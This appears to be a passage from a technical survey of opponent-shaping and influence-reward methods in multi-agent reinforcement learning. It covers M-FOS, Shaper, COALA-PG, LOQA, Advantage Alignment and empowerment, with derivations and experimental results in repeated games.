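The Good Shepherd, a simpler method published at about the same time as M-FOS, uses a network without memory and keeps a single policy for the whole meta-episode. In the example above, the best constant *x* is about 0.72 and earns agent 1 roughly 21.6, compared with 26.9 when it changes *x* over time. In competitive games, a fixed policy can lose all the benefit of shaping. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where a learning co-player will find the best reply to any fixed policy except the fully random one.

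Khan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of memory. History is what the agent has observed so far in the current episode. An agent needs it to answer a defection with a defection. Context is what the agent has observed across the episodes of a meta-episode, and it contains evidence of how the co-player is learning. An agent could use context to detect a change in the co-player's learning rate or to infer the co-player's goal.

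M-FOS captures history in its lower network and context in its upper one. Shaper, the method that Khan and colleagues propose, uses a single recurrent network for both:

action ~ π(· | history, context)

Shaper's only architectural trick is that it keeps its memory until the meta-episode ends, whereas a naive learner clears its memory after every episode. Shaper's weights stay fixed throughout the meta-episode, so any change in its behaviour between episodes comes from what it remembers. The network outputs only moves in the ordinary game, with no separate meta-action. Khan and colleagues describe Shaper as a special case of M-FOS. In their matrix games, Shaper has 1,104 parameters, compared with 5,360 for M-FOS.

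One experiment tested whether context matters by stopping the co-player's learning after two episodes. Shaper switched to exploiting the frozen policy, but a version without context didn't change its behavior. The distinction between the two kinds of memory isn't always clear, though. When episodes were 100 rounds long, a version that cleared its memory after each one could still shape its co-player in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Evidently, a long enough history within one episode can reveal what the co-player has learned.

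A complication is that learners usually play many games in parallel and update on the whole batch. Shaper has a separate memory for each game, so no single memory contains everything that determined the co-player's update. Khan and colleagues handle this by blending each memory with the average over the batch:

*h* ← λ · (average *h*) + (1 − λ) · *h*

The M-FOS paper used batch averaging without discussing it in detail. Khan and colleagues found that it sped up M-FOS in the prisoner's dilemma and made little difference to Shaper.

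Shaper is trained with evolution strategies, which add random noise to the weights, measure each noisy copy's total reward over a meta-episode, and shift the weights towards the copies that did well. This avoids gradients but uses a lot of experience. Training on the prisoner's dilemma repeated this process 5,000 times, with 1,000 copies each time and 100 episodes per meta-episode, which comes to at least 500 million co-player updates. Training on the largest grid game took about five days on eight GPUs.

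### COALA-PG: credit for changing a whole batch

A policy gradient should need less experience than evolution because it uses information about individual actions. Meulemans and colleagues derived COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients), a policy gradient for a single network like Shaper's. The derivation depends on tracking which rewards an action can affect.

Suppose the agent and a naive learner play *B* games in parallel. At the end of each episode, the naive learner averages its gradient over all *B* games and takes one step. The agent wants to maximise its return averaged over the *B* games and summed over the meta-episode. The gradient is

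∇*J* = E[ Σ_*b* Σ_*l* *g*(*b*, *l*) · (*N*(*b*, *l*) + *F*(*l*)) / *B* ]

Here *g*(*b*, *l*) is the gradient of the log-probability of the action taken at step *l* of game *b*, given everything observed in that game since the meta-episode began. *N*(*b*, *l*) is the agent's reward in game *b* from that step to the end of the current episode. *F*(*l*) is its reward in later episodes, summed over all *B* games.

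The proof starts from the standard policy gradient, which credits each action with every later reward in any of the games. Until the co-player updates, an action in one game can't affect the others, so the other games' rewards in the current episode cancel on average. The remaining rewards, from the action's own game, make up *N*. After the update, the same changed co-player plays in every game, so the later rewards from all the games make up *F*.

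Suppose *B* = 16 and the agent loses 1 point immediately by cooperating in one game. Cooperating also shifts the co-player's update slightly, which later gains the agent 0.1 in each of the 16 games. The total gain of 1.6 exceeds the loss of 1, so cooperating is worthwhile. COALA-PG gives the action a credit of (−1 + 1.6)/16, or about +0.04. An agent that counted only rewards from the game in which it acted would calculate −1 + 0.1 = −0.9 and learn to defect.

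M-FOS makes a related error when trained by policy gradient. Lu and colleagues didn't say in their paper how to treat the batch, so Meulemans and colleagues reconstructed the rule from the published code. Under this rule, the credit for an action is *N* + *F*/*B*. The later rewards are correctly averaged over the batch, but the current episode's reward is missing its factor of 1/*B*, so it is weighted *B* times too heavily. In the example, the credit is again −1 + 1.6/16 = −0.9. The larger the batch, the smaller the share of the gradient that comes from shaping. Meulemans and colleagues measured the two parts of the gradient during training and found this imbalance in M-FOS but not in COALA-PG.

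This criticism applies only to some versions of M-FOS. With a batch size of one, the two rules are identical. Genetic algorithms and evolution strategies are also unaffected, because they score each set of weights by its total return and don't assign credit to individual actions.

COALA-PG also sums the gradients from the *B* games instead of averaging them. Each action contributes only about 1/*B* of the naive learner's update, so averaging would shrink the shaping signal towards zero in large batches.

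Meulemans and colleagues proved that COALA-PG follows the gradient of an objective much like LOLA's if the agent ignores earlier episodes when choosing its moves and the naive learners start from the current parameters of the agent's real co-players. Unlike LOLA's, this objective counts the returns along the whole course of learning and treats the co-player's updates as random. COALA-PG needs no second derivatives, because it measures statistically how the agent's actions changed the games that the co-player learned from. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that if an agent has an accurate model of its co-player, differentiating through that model can give more detailed information.

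COALA-PG requires knowing when the co-player updates and which games feed into each update, but not the co-player's parameters, rewards or learning rule. The co-player must also learn enough within one meta-episode for shaping to be useful. In complex games, a co-player that starts from scratch can learn too slowly for this, so in some experiments Meulemans and colleagues started the naive learners as copies of the agents they were training.

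### LOQA: changing what the co-player's actions are worth

M-FOS, Shaper and COALA-PG all need to watch a co-player learn many times over. Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, replaced this experience with an assumption about how the co-player chooses. Let *Q*₂(*s*, *b*) be the co-player's action value, the return it can expect after taking action *b* in situation *s*. LOQA (learning with opponent Q-learning awareness) assumes that

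π₂(*b* | *s*) = exp *Q*₂(*s*, *b*) / Σ_*b*′ exp *Q*₂(*s*, *b*′)

If defecting is worth 4 to the co-player and cooperating is worth 3, it defects with probability 0.73. If agent 1 starts retaliating and the value of defecting falls to 2, the probability falls to 0.27.

The co-player's action values depend on how agent 1 will respond, and therefore on θ₁. This makes the co-player's assumed policy differentiable with respect to agent 1's parameters, so the policy gradient acquires a second term:

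∇*V*₁ = E[ Σ_*t* *A*₁(*t*) · ∇_θ₁ (log π₁(*a*_*t* | *s*_*t*) + log π₂(*b*_*t* | *s*_*t*)) ]

Here *a*_*t* and *b*_*t* are the two agents' actions at step *t*, and *A*₁(*t*) is agent 1's advantage, which in this formula depends on both actions. The first term is the usual one, and the second changes agent 1's behaviour to make co-player actions that were good for agent 1 more valuable to the co-player.

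To compute the second term, LOQA uses the co-player's rewards over the rest of the episode to estimate *Q*₂ for the action the co-player took. It then works out how agent 1's later moves affected those rewards. For the actions the co-player didn't take, LOQA uses a value function, either the co-player's own or agent 1's estimate of it. LOQA needs about as much computation as ordinary policy-gradient learning. Aghajohari and colleagues report training their Coin Game agents in two hours on one GPU, compared with eight hours for POLA, the version of LOLA that measures updates by changes in behaviour.

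"LOQA: Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness" lists two limitations. The method can't shape a co-player whose choices don't follow its own action values, and it works only with a discrete set of actions.

### Advantage Alignment, step by step

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced LOQA's shaping term to products of advantages. They assume that each agent learns to maximise its own return, and that the co-player chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(β*Q*₂). Here β sets how strongly the co-player favours better actions, and at β = 0 it chooses uniformly at random.

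First, take the logarithm of the co-player's policy:

log π₂(*b* | *s*) = β*Q*₂(*s*, *b*) − log *Z*(*s*)

*Z*(*s*) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It depends on the situation but not on the action taken, and agent 1's advantage averages to zero in every situation, so *Z* drops out of the expected gradient. The shaping term becomes

β E[ Σ_*k* γ^*k* *A*₁(*k*) ∇_θ₁ *Q*₂(*s*_*k*, *b*_*k*) ]

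The derivation next splits *Q*₂ into the co-player's immediate reward and γ times *V*₂(*s*_*k*+1), the co-player's expected return from the next step onwards. It keeps only agent 1's influence on the second part and ignores the effect of agent 1's simultaneous move at step *k*. The gradient of *Q*₂ is then γ∇*V*₂(*s*_*k*+1).

The policy-gradient formula works for any return that depends on agent 1's actions, including the co-player's:

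∇_θ₁ *V*₂(*s*_*k*+1) = E[ Σ_*t*>*k* γ^(*t*−*k*−1) *A*₂(*t*) *g*₁(*t*) ]

where *g*₁(*t*) is the gradient of the log-probability of agent 1's action at step *t*. Here *A*₂(*t*) measures how much better the two agents' moves at step *t* were for the co-player than its average in that situation.

Strictly, each of these expectations calls for its own set of simulated futures. Duque and colleagues use the future that actually followed, a shortcut that had worked for LOQA. Substituting and swapping the order of the sums gives

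β E[ Σ_*t* γ^*t* ( Σ_*k*<*t* *A*₁(*k*) ) *A*₂(*t*) *g*₁(*t*) ]

The published formula has additional factors of γ, which make older advantages count for less. In it, agent 1 learns by the ordinary policy gradient but replaces its advantage with

*A*\*(*t*) = *A*₁(*t*) + βγ ( Σ_*k*<*t* γ^(*t*−*k*) *A*₁(*k*) ) *A*₂(*t*)

In their code, Duque and colleagues used another weighting for the shaping term, the plain sum of past advantages divided by 1 + *t*, because it worked better. The modified advantage can be used directly in PPO. With more than two agents, *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* adds one shaping term for each co-player.

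Duque and colleagues also used the shaping term to relate the earlier methods. They proved that LOQA's version is the same term multiplied by one minus the probability of the co-player's action, so LOQA shapes less when that action was almost certain. They also rewrote LOLA's update as a sum of products of the two agents' advantages, but that proof requires the gradients of the co-player's log-probabilities to be orthonormal, which is a strong condition for a neural network.

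### How reward and punishment follow from the signs

The shaping term multiplies agent 1's past advantages by the co-player's current advantage. Agent 1's current action becomes more probable if the product is positive and less probable if it is negative.

| Agent 1's past advantages | Co-player's present advantage | Agent 1's current action becomes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | More probable | Agent 1 rewards the co-player |
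| Positive | Negative | Less probable | Agent 1 avoids harming the co-player |
| Negative | Positive | Less probable | Agent 1 withholds a benefit |
| Negative | Negative | More probable | Agent 1 punishes the co-player |

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) explains the rule similarly: after a bad run for agent 1, the term discourages actions that would improve agent 2's return, and after a good run it encourages them.

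In the prisoner's dilemma, this leads to tit-for-tat. With the payoffs that Foerster and colleagues used, defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 2. If both agents still cooperate at random half the time and play two rounds, cooperating in the second round has an average advantage of −0.5 for agent 1 and +1 for the co-player. With a shaping weight of 2 and no discounting, agent 1's modified advantage of cooperating in that round is −0.5 + 2*S*, where *S* is its advantage in the first round.

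| First round (agent 1's move first) | *S* | Modified advantage of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|
| CC | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| CD | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| DC | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| DD | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Agent 1 learns to cooperate after the co-player cooperates and defect after the co-player defects, which is tit-for-tat, (1, 0, 1, 0). Without the shaping term, all four entries would be −0.5 and agent 1 would learn to defect in every case. Agent 1 is pushed towards cooperating after CC only if the weight is above 1.

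There are no past advantages on the opening move, so agent 1 at first still learns to defect there. This can change in a longer game once the co-player has learned to reciprocate, because the co-player then responds to an opening cooperation by cooperating. In the 16-round games used by Duque and colleagues, the agents ended up with policies close to tit-for-tat.

Under this rule, agent 1's advantages are positive whenever it does better than it expected, whether or not the outcome is fair. In the second table, the strongest push towards cooperating comes after agent 1 defects against a cooperator. An agent that has come to expect a large share could also treat an equal split as a bad result and punish it.

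Duque and colleagues proved that the shaping term vanishes at a Nash equilibrium, because every action an agent uses there has zero advantage. LOLA, by contrast, can push agents away from a stable fixed point. But unconditional mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, so Advantage Alignment has to steer agents towards cooperation before they settle into defection.

### What each method needs

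LOQA and Advantage Alignment require access to a co-player's rewards, but they don't require thousands of runs in which the co-player learns from scratch. An Advantage Alignment agent trains a second value function on the co-player's rewards to estimate *A*₂. Duque and colleagues tested it in a bargaining game where each agent normally knows only its own valuations. They made the valuations public because the comparison with ordinary PPO would otherwise have been unfair.

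M-FOS, Shaper and COALA-PG can work without the co-player's rewards, but they need co-players that can be restarted repeatedly. This is easy to arrange in a simulation. An agent that meets a particular person or company only once would have to train on simulated stand-ins and rely on the real co-player learning in a similar way.

The table includes LOLA for comparison.

| Method | Co-player's parameters | Co-player's rewards | Co-player's learning rule | Many observed updates | Main cost | Where its assumptions fail |
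|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Needed, or estimated from actions | Needed | Assumes naive gradient steps | Not needed | Noisy second derivatives | The co-player learns in another way or at another rate |
| M-FOS | Needed in the matrix-game version only | Not needed | Not needed | Needed | Two networks in larger games; many restarted co-players | The co-player's learning rule changes; with policy gradients, large batches drown out shaping |
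| Shaper | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed | Very large amounts of simulated play | The co-player learns differently from those in training |
| COALA-PG | Not needed | Not needed | Needs only the timing of updates and the batch used | Needed | Long histories and many parallel games | Update times are unknown, or the co-player learns too slowly |
| LOQA | Not needed | Needed | Assumes choices follow action values | Not needed | Close to ordinary policy-gradient learning | The co-player ignores its action values, or actions are continuous |
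| Advantage Alignment | Not needed | Needed | Assumes choices follow action values and the co-player keeps learning | Not needed | Ordinary policy-gradient learning plus a second value function | The co-player follows a fixed rule, or its rewards are hidden |

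## Derivations: what an influence reward pays for

Unlike the shaping methods, an influence reward adds to what the game itself pays the agent, so its effect depends on what exactly it measures. Jaques and colleagues define influence with three quantities from information theory, all measured here in bits:

- Entropy, *H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*), is the uncertainty about *X*. It is 1 bit for a fair coin, 0.47 bits for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and 0 for a certainty.
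- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, *D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)], measures how far the distribution *p* departs from *q*. It is 0 only if the two are identical.
- Mutual information, *I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*), is the average amount by which learning *Y* reduces the uncertainty about *X*.

### The reward for one action

At each step the agent receives *r* = α*e* + β*c*, where *e* is the game's reward, *c* is the influence reward, and α and β are weights that the designer chooses. With one co-player,

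*c* = *D*( *p*(*b* | *a*, *s*) ‖ *p*(*b* | *s*) )

Here *a* is the action the agent took, *b* is the co-player's action and *s* is the co-player's situation. With several co-players, the agent receives the sum of one such term for each.

Suppose the agent reaches a fork and goes left or right with equal probability. The co-player sees this and goes the same way 90% of the time. If the agent has just gone left, the calculation runs as follows:

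1. Take the co-player's action probabilities given what the agent did: 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right.
2. Replace the agent's action with the one it didn't take, and leave everything else as it was. If the agent had gone right, the probabilities would have been 0.1 and 0.9.
3. Average the two distributions, weighting each by how likely the agent was to take that action. This gives 0.5 and 0.5, which is how the co-player would look to someone who didn't know what the agent had done.
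4. Compute the divergence of the distribution in step 1 from the average: 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits.

The agent earns 0.53 even if the co-player happens to go right this time, because the formula uses only the probabilities of the co-player's moves. Jaques and colleagues also tried a version that uses the actual move, log₂ [*p*(*b* | *a*, *s*)/*p*(*b* | *s*)]. Here the reward is 0.85 when the co-player follows and −2.32 when it doesn't, which again averages 0.53. They found that the method worked with either version.

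The weights in step 3 make the reward depend on how often the agent takes each action. Suppose the agent goes left 99% of the time and the co-player is as responsive as before. Going left earns about 0.0005 bits, because the co-player would almost certainly have seen a left turn anyway. Going right earns 2.4 bits. The average is only 0.02 bits, so the reward encourages the agent to vary its own behaviour as well as to find a responsive co-player.

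### Separating influence from coincidence

Two agents can act alike without either affecting the other. If both step aside whenever a bell rings, their actions are strongly correlated, but changing one agent's action would not change the other's. The counterfactual in step 2 excludes this correlation by holding the bell fixed.

This works only if the calculation holds fixed everything else that could have affected both actions. Jaques and colleagues therefore condition on the co-player's view of the game and on the internal memory of its recurrent network, which retains information from earlier steps. As a result, *c* covers only the immediate effect of the current action. An agent that permanently changes a co-player's policy gets no influence reward for the change itself, although it may get more later if the co-player has become more responsive.

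The basic version also needs a fixed order of moves. In its causal diagram, the agent's action affects the co-player's action within the same step. If the co-player's action also affected the agent's, the diagram would contain a cycle and neither action could be computed first. Jaques and colleagues avoid this by dividing the agents into influencers, which move first and receive the reward, and the rest, which see the influencers' actions before choosing their own. Influencers therefore can't influence each other. The agent also needs direct access to the co-player's policy network to compute what the co-player would have done in response to a different action.

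### Using a learned model of the co-player

A second version removes both restrictions. Each agent has extra network layers that learn to predict the other agents' next actions from their last actions and the agent's own view. The agent computes its counterfactuals with this model, so it can watch its co-players without access to their policies or rewards.

The influence now runs from the agent's action at one step to the co-player's action at the next. Because causes come before effects, every agent can influence every other without creating a cycle in the diagram. The game state could still be a common cause of the agent's action and whatever happens afterwards. Jaques and colleagues note that conditioning on the agent's own view is enough to block this route. They also give the model the agent's memory and the co-player's last action, which help it predict.

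To predict how a co-player will respond a step later, the model must implicitly learn how the game works and what the co-player remembers, which is hard. Jaques and colleagues give the reward only when the co-player is in view, because predictions about an unseen co-player are less accurate. They acknowledge that this could encourage agents to stay close to one another. The reward depends on predicted influence, so if the model wrongly predicts that a co-player will react to some action, the agent is rewarded for taking that action until training corrects the model.

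### The average reward is mutual information

To find what the agent earns on average, weight the reward for each action by the probability of taking it:

Σ_*a* *p*(*a* | *s*) *D*( *p*(*b* | *a*, *s*) ‖ *p*(*b* | *s*) ) = Σ_*a*,*b* *p*(*a*, *b* | *s*) log₂ [ *p*(*b* | *a*, *s*) / *p*(*b* | *s*) ]

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the sum splits into two entropies:

E[*c*] = *H*(*B* | *s*) − *H*(*B* | *A*, *s*) = *I*(*A*; *B* | *s*)

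*A* and *B* are the two agents' actions treated as random variables. The expected reward is therefore the mutual information between them.

Mutual information is symmetric. It would be the same if the co-player moved first and the agent copied it, so the direction of influence has to come from the causal assumptions. Jaques and colleagues also caution that an agent trained on *c* may not maximise mutual information, since that depends on how learning proceeds.

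The reward is highest when the co-player's behaviour varies, which makes *H*(*B* | *s*) large, and when what the agent has just done determines that behaviour, which makes *H*(*B* | *A*, *s*) small.

### Three co-players

The table shows the reward the agent at the fork would earn with each of three co-players if it goes left and right equally often. The last two columns give the success rate of an observer who guesses the co-player's most likely move.

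| Co-player | Entropy of its action | Entropy once the agent's action is known | Average reward | Correct guesses without the agent's action | Correct guesses with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the agent 90% of the time | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 50% | 90% |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Goes the opposite way 90% of the time | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 50% | 90% |

The agent gets no influence reward from the co-player that always goes left, because the agent's action makes no difference to what it does. A reward for keeping a partner's behaviour stable, which other researchers have tried, would favour this co-player. The agent also gets no influence reward from a co-player that tosses a coin. That co-player's behaviour varies, but the agent's action doesn't help to predict it.

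The reward depends on the variety of a co-player's actions as well as their conditional predictability, so greater variety can make up for less reliable following. For example, a co-player that uses four options equally often and follows the agent 90% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other three, yields 1.37 bits. A co-player with two equally used options that always follows the agent yields only 1 bit, although it is easier to predict.

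A single action can also earn a large reward by making the co-player harder to predict. Suppose the agent goes left nine times in ten, and the co-player then always goes left too. When the agent goes right, the co-player picks a side at random. The co-player's action has an entropy of 0.29 bits before the agent moves and 1 bit after the agent goes right. The agent still earns 1.2 bits for going right, because the co-player's probabilities have changed a lot. Only the average reward over all the agent's actions equals the gain in predictability.

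The agent earns the same reward from a co-player that follows it as from one that goes the opposite way, because swapping the labels "left" and "right" on the co-player's move turns one case into the other and leaves every entropy unchanged. The formula doesn't include the co-player's payoff, so the rewards are equal even if the first co-player follows because the agent leads it to food and the second runs because the agent attacks it.

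The agent's own payoff counts only through *e*. If chasing the co-player lowers that payoff by 1 point per step and the alternative is to have no influence, the chase is still worthwhile when β is more than about 1.9 times α. The agent would then harm both players to get the influence reward.

In *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025) found both kinds of influence in trained agents. They measured how each agent's actions changed its co-players' expected returns and their certainty about what to do. In a foraging game where agents must surround an apple together, when one agent moved next to the apple, its teammates became more certain and their expected returns rose. In a game of tag, approaching predators also made the prey more certain, probably because it had settled on running away,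 but lowered its expected return. In *MAGIC*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a later method that shrinks the influence reward when the team's advantage is low, since strong influence can hurt the team.

### Can a message have harmful influence?

Jaques and colleagues argue that an agent avoids this problem if it influences its co-player only through messages. In this version, *c* compares the co-player's action probabilities given the agent's last message with the average of those probabilities over the messages the agent might have sent. The messages have no effect on the game itself, so a co-player trained only on the game's reward can ignore them. It should learn to respond to messages only if they help it increase its return.

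The argument holds only if the co-player has enough experience to tell good messages from bad. Jaques and colleagues point out that an agent that lies would lose its influence because their agents meet repeatedly, but that this may not happen in a single encounter.

A message can also be worth heeding without leaving the co-player better off. Suppose the agent signals "I will punish you unless you give way", and does punish co-players that stand firm. A co-player does better by heeding the signal than by ignoring it, but it might have done better still with an agent that never made threats. The extortioner in the prisoner's dilemma puts its co-player in the same position.

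### Empowerment: control over one's own future

Jaques and colleagues describe their reward as a social form of empowerment, an older idea about what might motivate an agent that has no particular task. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, present it as a measure of the options that are available and visible to an organism. Formally, it is the most information that an agent's actions could carry about what it later observes:

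*E*(*s*) = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*)

where *S*′ is the agent's future observation. An agent that can reliably reach any one of four places has 2 bits of empowerment. If all its actions lead to the same place, it has none. Mutual information splits here as it did before, and *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that empowerment is high where an agent can bring about varied outcomes, each predictable from its action.

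Because it takes a maximum over action probabilities, empowerment measures potential influence. *Empowerment* (2013) stresses that the probabilities that achieve this maximum are different from the ones the agent follows. The agent that went left 99% of the time earned an influence reward of 0.02 bits, but its potential influence over the same co-player was 0.53 bits, since it could have started varying its moves at any time.

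Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, extended empowerment to a second agent to build villains for video games. Their computer-controlled character picks the action that maximises a weighted sum of three quantities: its own empowerment (weight 0.5), the player's empowerment (−0.5), and transfer empowerment (0.1), the character's potential influence on what the player will observe. The character doesn't learn. It calculates these quantities by looking three moves ahead, assuming that the player moves at random.

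Transfer empowerment keeps the character close enough to the player to affect it. Unlike an influence reward, it concerns the player's observations, including position and health. A character that can push the player to different positions has transfer empowerment even if the player always tries to make the same move, but the character's influence reward would be 0.

In one scenario, the character could push the player into lava and heal the player. It pushed the player in, waited until the player was nearly dead, and then healed the player, but never enough for the player to get back to safety. An observer who saw only the healing would have taken it for help. Guckelsberger and colleagues explain that a living player gave the character something to control. When they lowered the weight on the character's own empowerment, the character let the player die.

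Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, go back to control over one's own future and treat the other agents as a source of noise. In one dimension, their measure comes to

*E* = ½ log₂ [ 1 + signal / (noise + interference) ]

The signal is the effect of the agent's own actions on its future state, and the interference is the effect of everyone else's. With a signal of 3, noise of 1 and no interference, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment. Interference of 2 cuts this to half a bit. An agent that maximises this measure therefore gains by stopping its co-player from interfering, whereas an influence reward would be zero if the co-player stopped reacting.

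Shah and colleagues tested this on two simulated pendulums joined by an elastic tendon, each with a motor at its hinge. The same selfish objective led to domination or cooperation, depending on the motors' relative strength. When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum tended to swing upright and hold the weaker one down. When the motors were similar in strength, both pendulums could end up upright, though each usually had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum would.

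They also tried an altruistic objective, in which one agent maximises the other's empowerment. This help let a pendulum get upright even though its motor was too weak to manage it alone. An influence reward has no comparable setting, because it doesn't specify whose interests the influence should serve.

Still, giving a co-player more empowerment doesn't necessarily help it get what it wants. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove this for an assistant that doesn't know a person's goal. Suppose a lift serves four floors, but every button leads to a wrong floor and no two lead to the same one. The passenger has 2 bits of empowerment, and anyone who knows the wiring can tell from the lift's movements which floor the passenger wanted, but the passenger never gets there. A panel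 of switches for ten decorative lamps would give the passenger 10 bits, but wouldn't help them reach that floor either.

The implication does hold in the other direction. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that if people can reliably attain whichever goal they have, outcomes must carry a good deal of information about the goal, and people's actions must have at least that much influence on outcomes. An assistant therefore has to measure whether people could attain their goals, because no amount of information guarantees that they can.

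### Rewards for revealing or hiding a goal

Mutual information can also make an agent's own behaviour easier or harder to read. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice knows which of several goals is worth a reward, and Bob has to work it out by watching her. Alice's training objective is

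E[*r*] + β *I*(*A*; *G* | *S*)

where *G* is the goal, *A* is Alice's action and *S* is her state. The information term is an average KL divergence, as in the influence reward, but it compares Alice's policy for the current goal with her policy averaged over all the goals. With a positive β, she learns to act differently for different goals, which lets Bob infer the goal from her actions. With a negative β, she acts as similarly as she can whatever the goal is.

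The designer chooses the sign of β based on whether Bob is a friend or a rival. Alice trains alone, without a model of Bob. An influence reward, in contrast, is given for changes in the co-player's behaviour and requires the co-player's policy or a model of it.

Strouse and colleagues first used a five-by-five grid with a possible goal in each of the top corners. When they rewarded Alice for revealing the goal, she moved towards the goal's side at once. When they penalised her for revealing it, she went straight up for as long as she could and turned at the last moment, which did not lengthen her route. They then trained Bob to race her. He took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice hid it than when she revealed it.

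In another game, Alice had to travel farther to hide her goal. She could take a short route to a key that opened only the right door, or a longer one to a master key that opened both. With a negative β, she learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs. When she did, Bob reached the door before her or at the same time in well under half of the episodes, compared with nearly all of them when she took the short route.

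The information term limits what Bob can learn about the goal from Alice's actions but doesn't guarantee that he learns it. If her actions carry no information about the goal, he can't do better than chance by watching them. Even if they carry a lot, he may be unable to decode it. He may also be unable to see her actions, for instance if she is a robot and they are forces applied to her joints. For such cases, Strouse and colleagues offer a version based on the information her states give about the goal, which requires counting how often she visits each state under each goal.

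## Experiments: shapers in repeated games and grid worlds

In the help-and-return game, a LOLA agent took the whole gain from cooperation with a naive learner. Experiments with small neural networks show how often shapers do this and what happens when two shapers play each other. Most of these experiments use the repeated prisoner's dilemma or a small grid world with a similar conflict of interest.

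### LOLA against itself and against a naive learner

Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of each kind in a memory-one prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player a reward of −1 per round and mutual defection gives −2.

| Pair | Gradients | Tit-for-tat | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | Exact | 20.8% | −1.98 |
| Two LOLA agents | Exact | 81.0% | −1.06 |
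| Two naive learners | Estimated from play | 20.0% | −1.98 |
| Two LOLA agents | Estimated from play | 66.4% | −1.17 |

The 20.8% for naive learners is puzzling because their returns show that they hardly ever cooperated. Fifty runs would average −1.98 if one pair cooperated throughout and the other 49 always defected. The measure may count partial agreement, since an agent that always defects makes the same move as tit-for-tat whenever its co-player has just defected. The returns are safer to rely on, and they show that LOLA pairs mostly cooperated.

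In a separate comparison, LOLA scored −1.28 against a naive learner, which scored −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners playing each other, who scored −1.99 each, but LOLA got about three-fifths of the combined gain. This outcome is milder than in the help-and-return game. Two LOLA agents did better than either, scoring −1.04 each. An agent in this game therefore gains by switching from naive learning to LOLA, whether its co-player uses naive learning or LOLA.

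Second-order LOLA, which assumes that its co-player uses LOLA, got −1.17 against a LOLA agent, less than the −1.04 that ordinary LOLA gets. When it played a naive learner, both agents got −1.46. Foerster and colleagues concluded that agents have no incentive to keep moving to higher orders of LOLA. They left open whether a method that searches more widely than a gradient step could exploit LOLA.

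### Shapers that plan further ahead

M-FOS and Shaper learn from their total reward over many updates by a co-player. Lu and colleagues used the same payoffs as Foerster and colleagues, with 100 updates per meta-episode, and ran each experiment ten times. Khan and colleagues used games of finite length and tested each trained shaper on 20 new naive learners. They also tested the Good Shepherd, which keeps one policy for the whole meta-episode. The set-ups differ, so small differences in score between papers mean little, but mutual defection scores about −2 in all of them.

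| Agent facing a naive learner | Source | Agent's score | Learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another naive learner | Foerster and colleagues | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | Foerster and colleagues | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| M-FOS, trained with PPO | Lu and colleagues | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS, trained with a genetic algorithm | Lu and colleagues | −0.745 | −1.69 |
| The Good Shepherd | Khan and colleagues | −1.0 | −1.3 |
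| M-FOS | Khan and colleagues | −0.6 | −2.3 |
| Shaper | Khan and colleagues | −0.1 | −2.8 |

An agent that always defects gets at least −2 a round in this game against any opponent, so a learner that averages −2.14 or −2.8 would have done better by always defecting. This is exploitation in the stronger sense, since the learner ends up worse off than it would with another naive learner. It is also worse for the learner than extortion, which never pushes a co-player below the mutual-defection payoff in the long run.

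Lu and colleagues found that M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates, then keeps switching between an extortion-like policy and plain defection. The learner starts to move towards defection in response, but it updates its policy only once per episode, and M-FOS draws it back towards cooperation before it gets far.

If M-FOS can exploit its co-player because the co-player learns slowly, a faster learner should do better. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS against a co-player that sees M-FOS's next policy and takes a thousand gradient steps towards the best reply before playing. M-FOS still got −0.71, which is better than the payoff for mutual cooperation, but its policy now resembled Press and Dyson's zero-determinant extortion. When the co-player adapts fully, M-FOS has to choose a policy to which cooperation is the best reply.

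M-FOS also showed that LOLA can be exploited. M-FOS got −0.73 against a LOLA agent, which got −2.09, but only when M-FOS was trained with a genetic algorithm. With PPO, the two agents got −1.03 and −1.02, close to mutual cooperation. The main results report the better of the two training methods. This one success doesn't show that a typical shaper would learn to exploit LOLA. Two M-FOS agents that trained together got −1.01 each and played roughly tit-for-tat.

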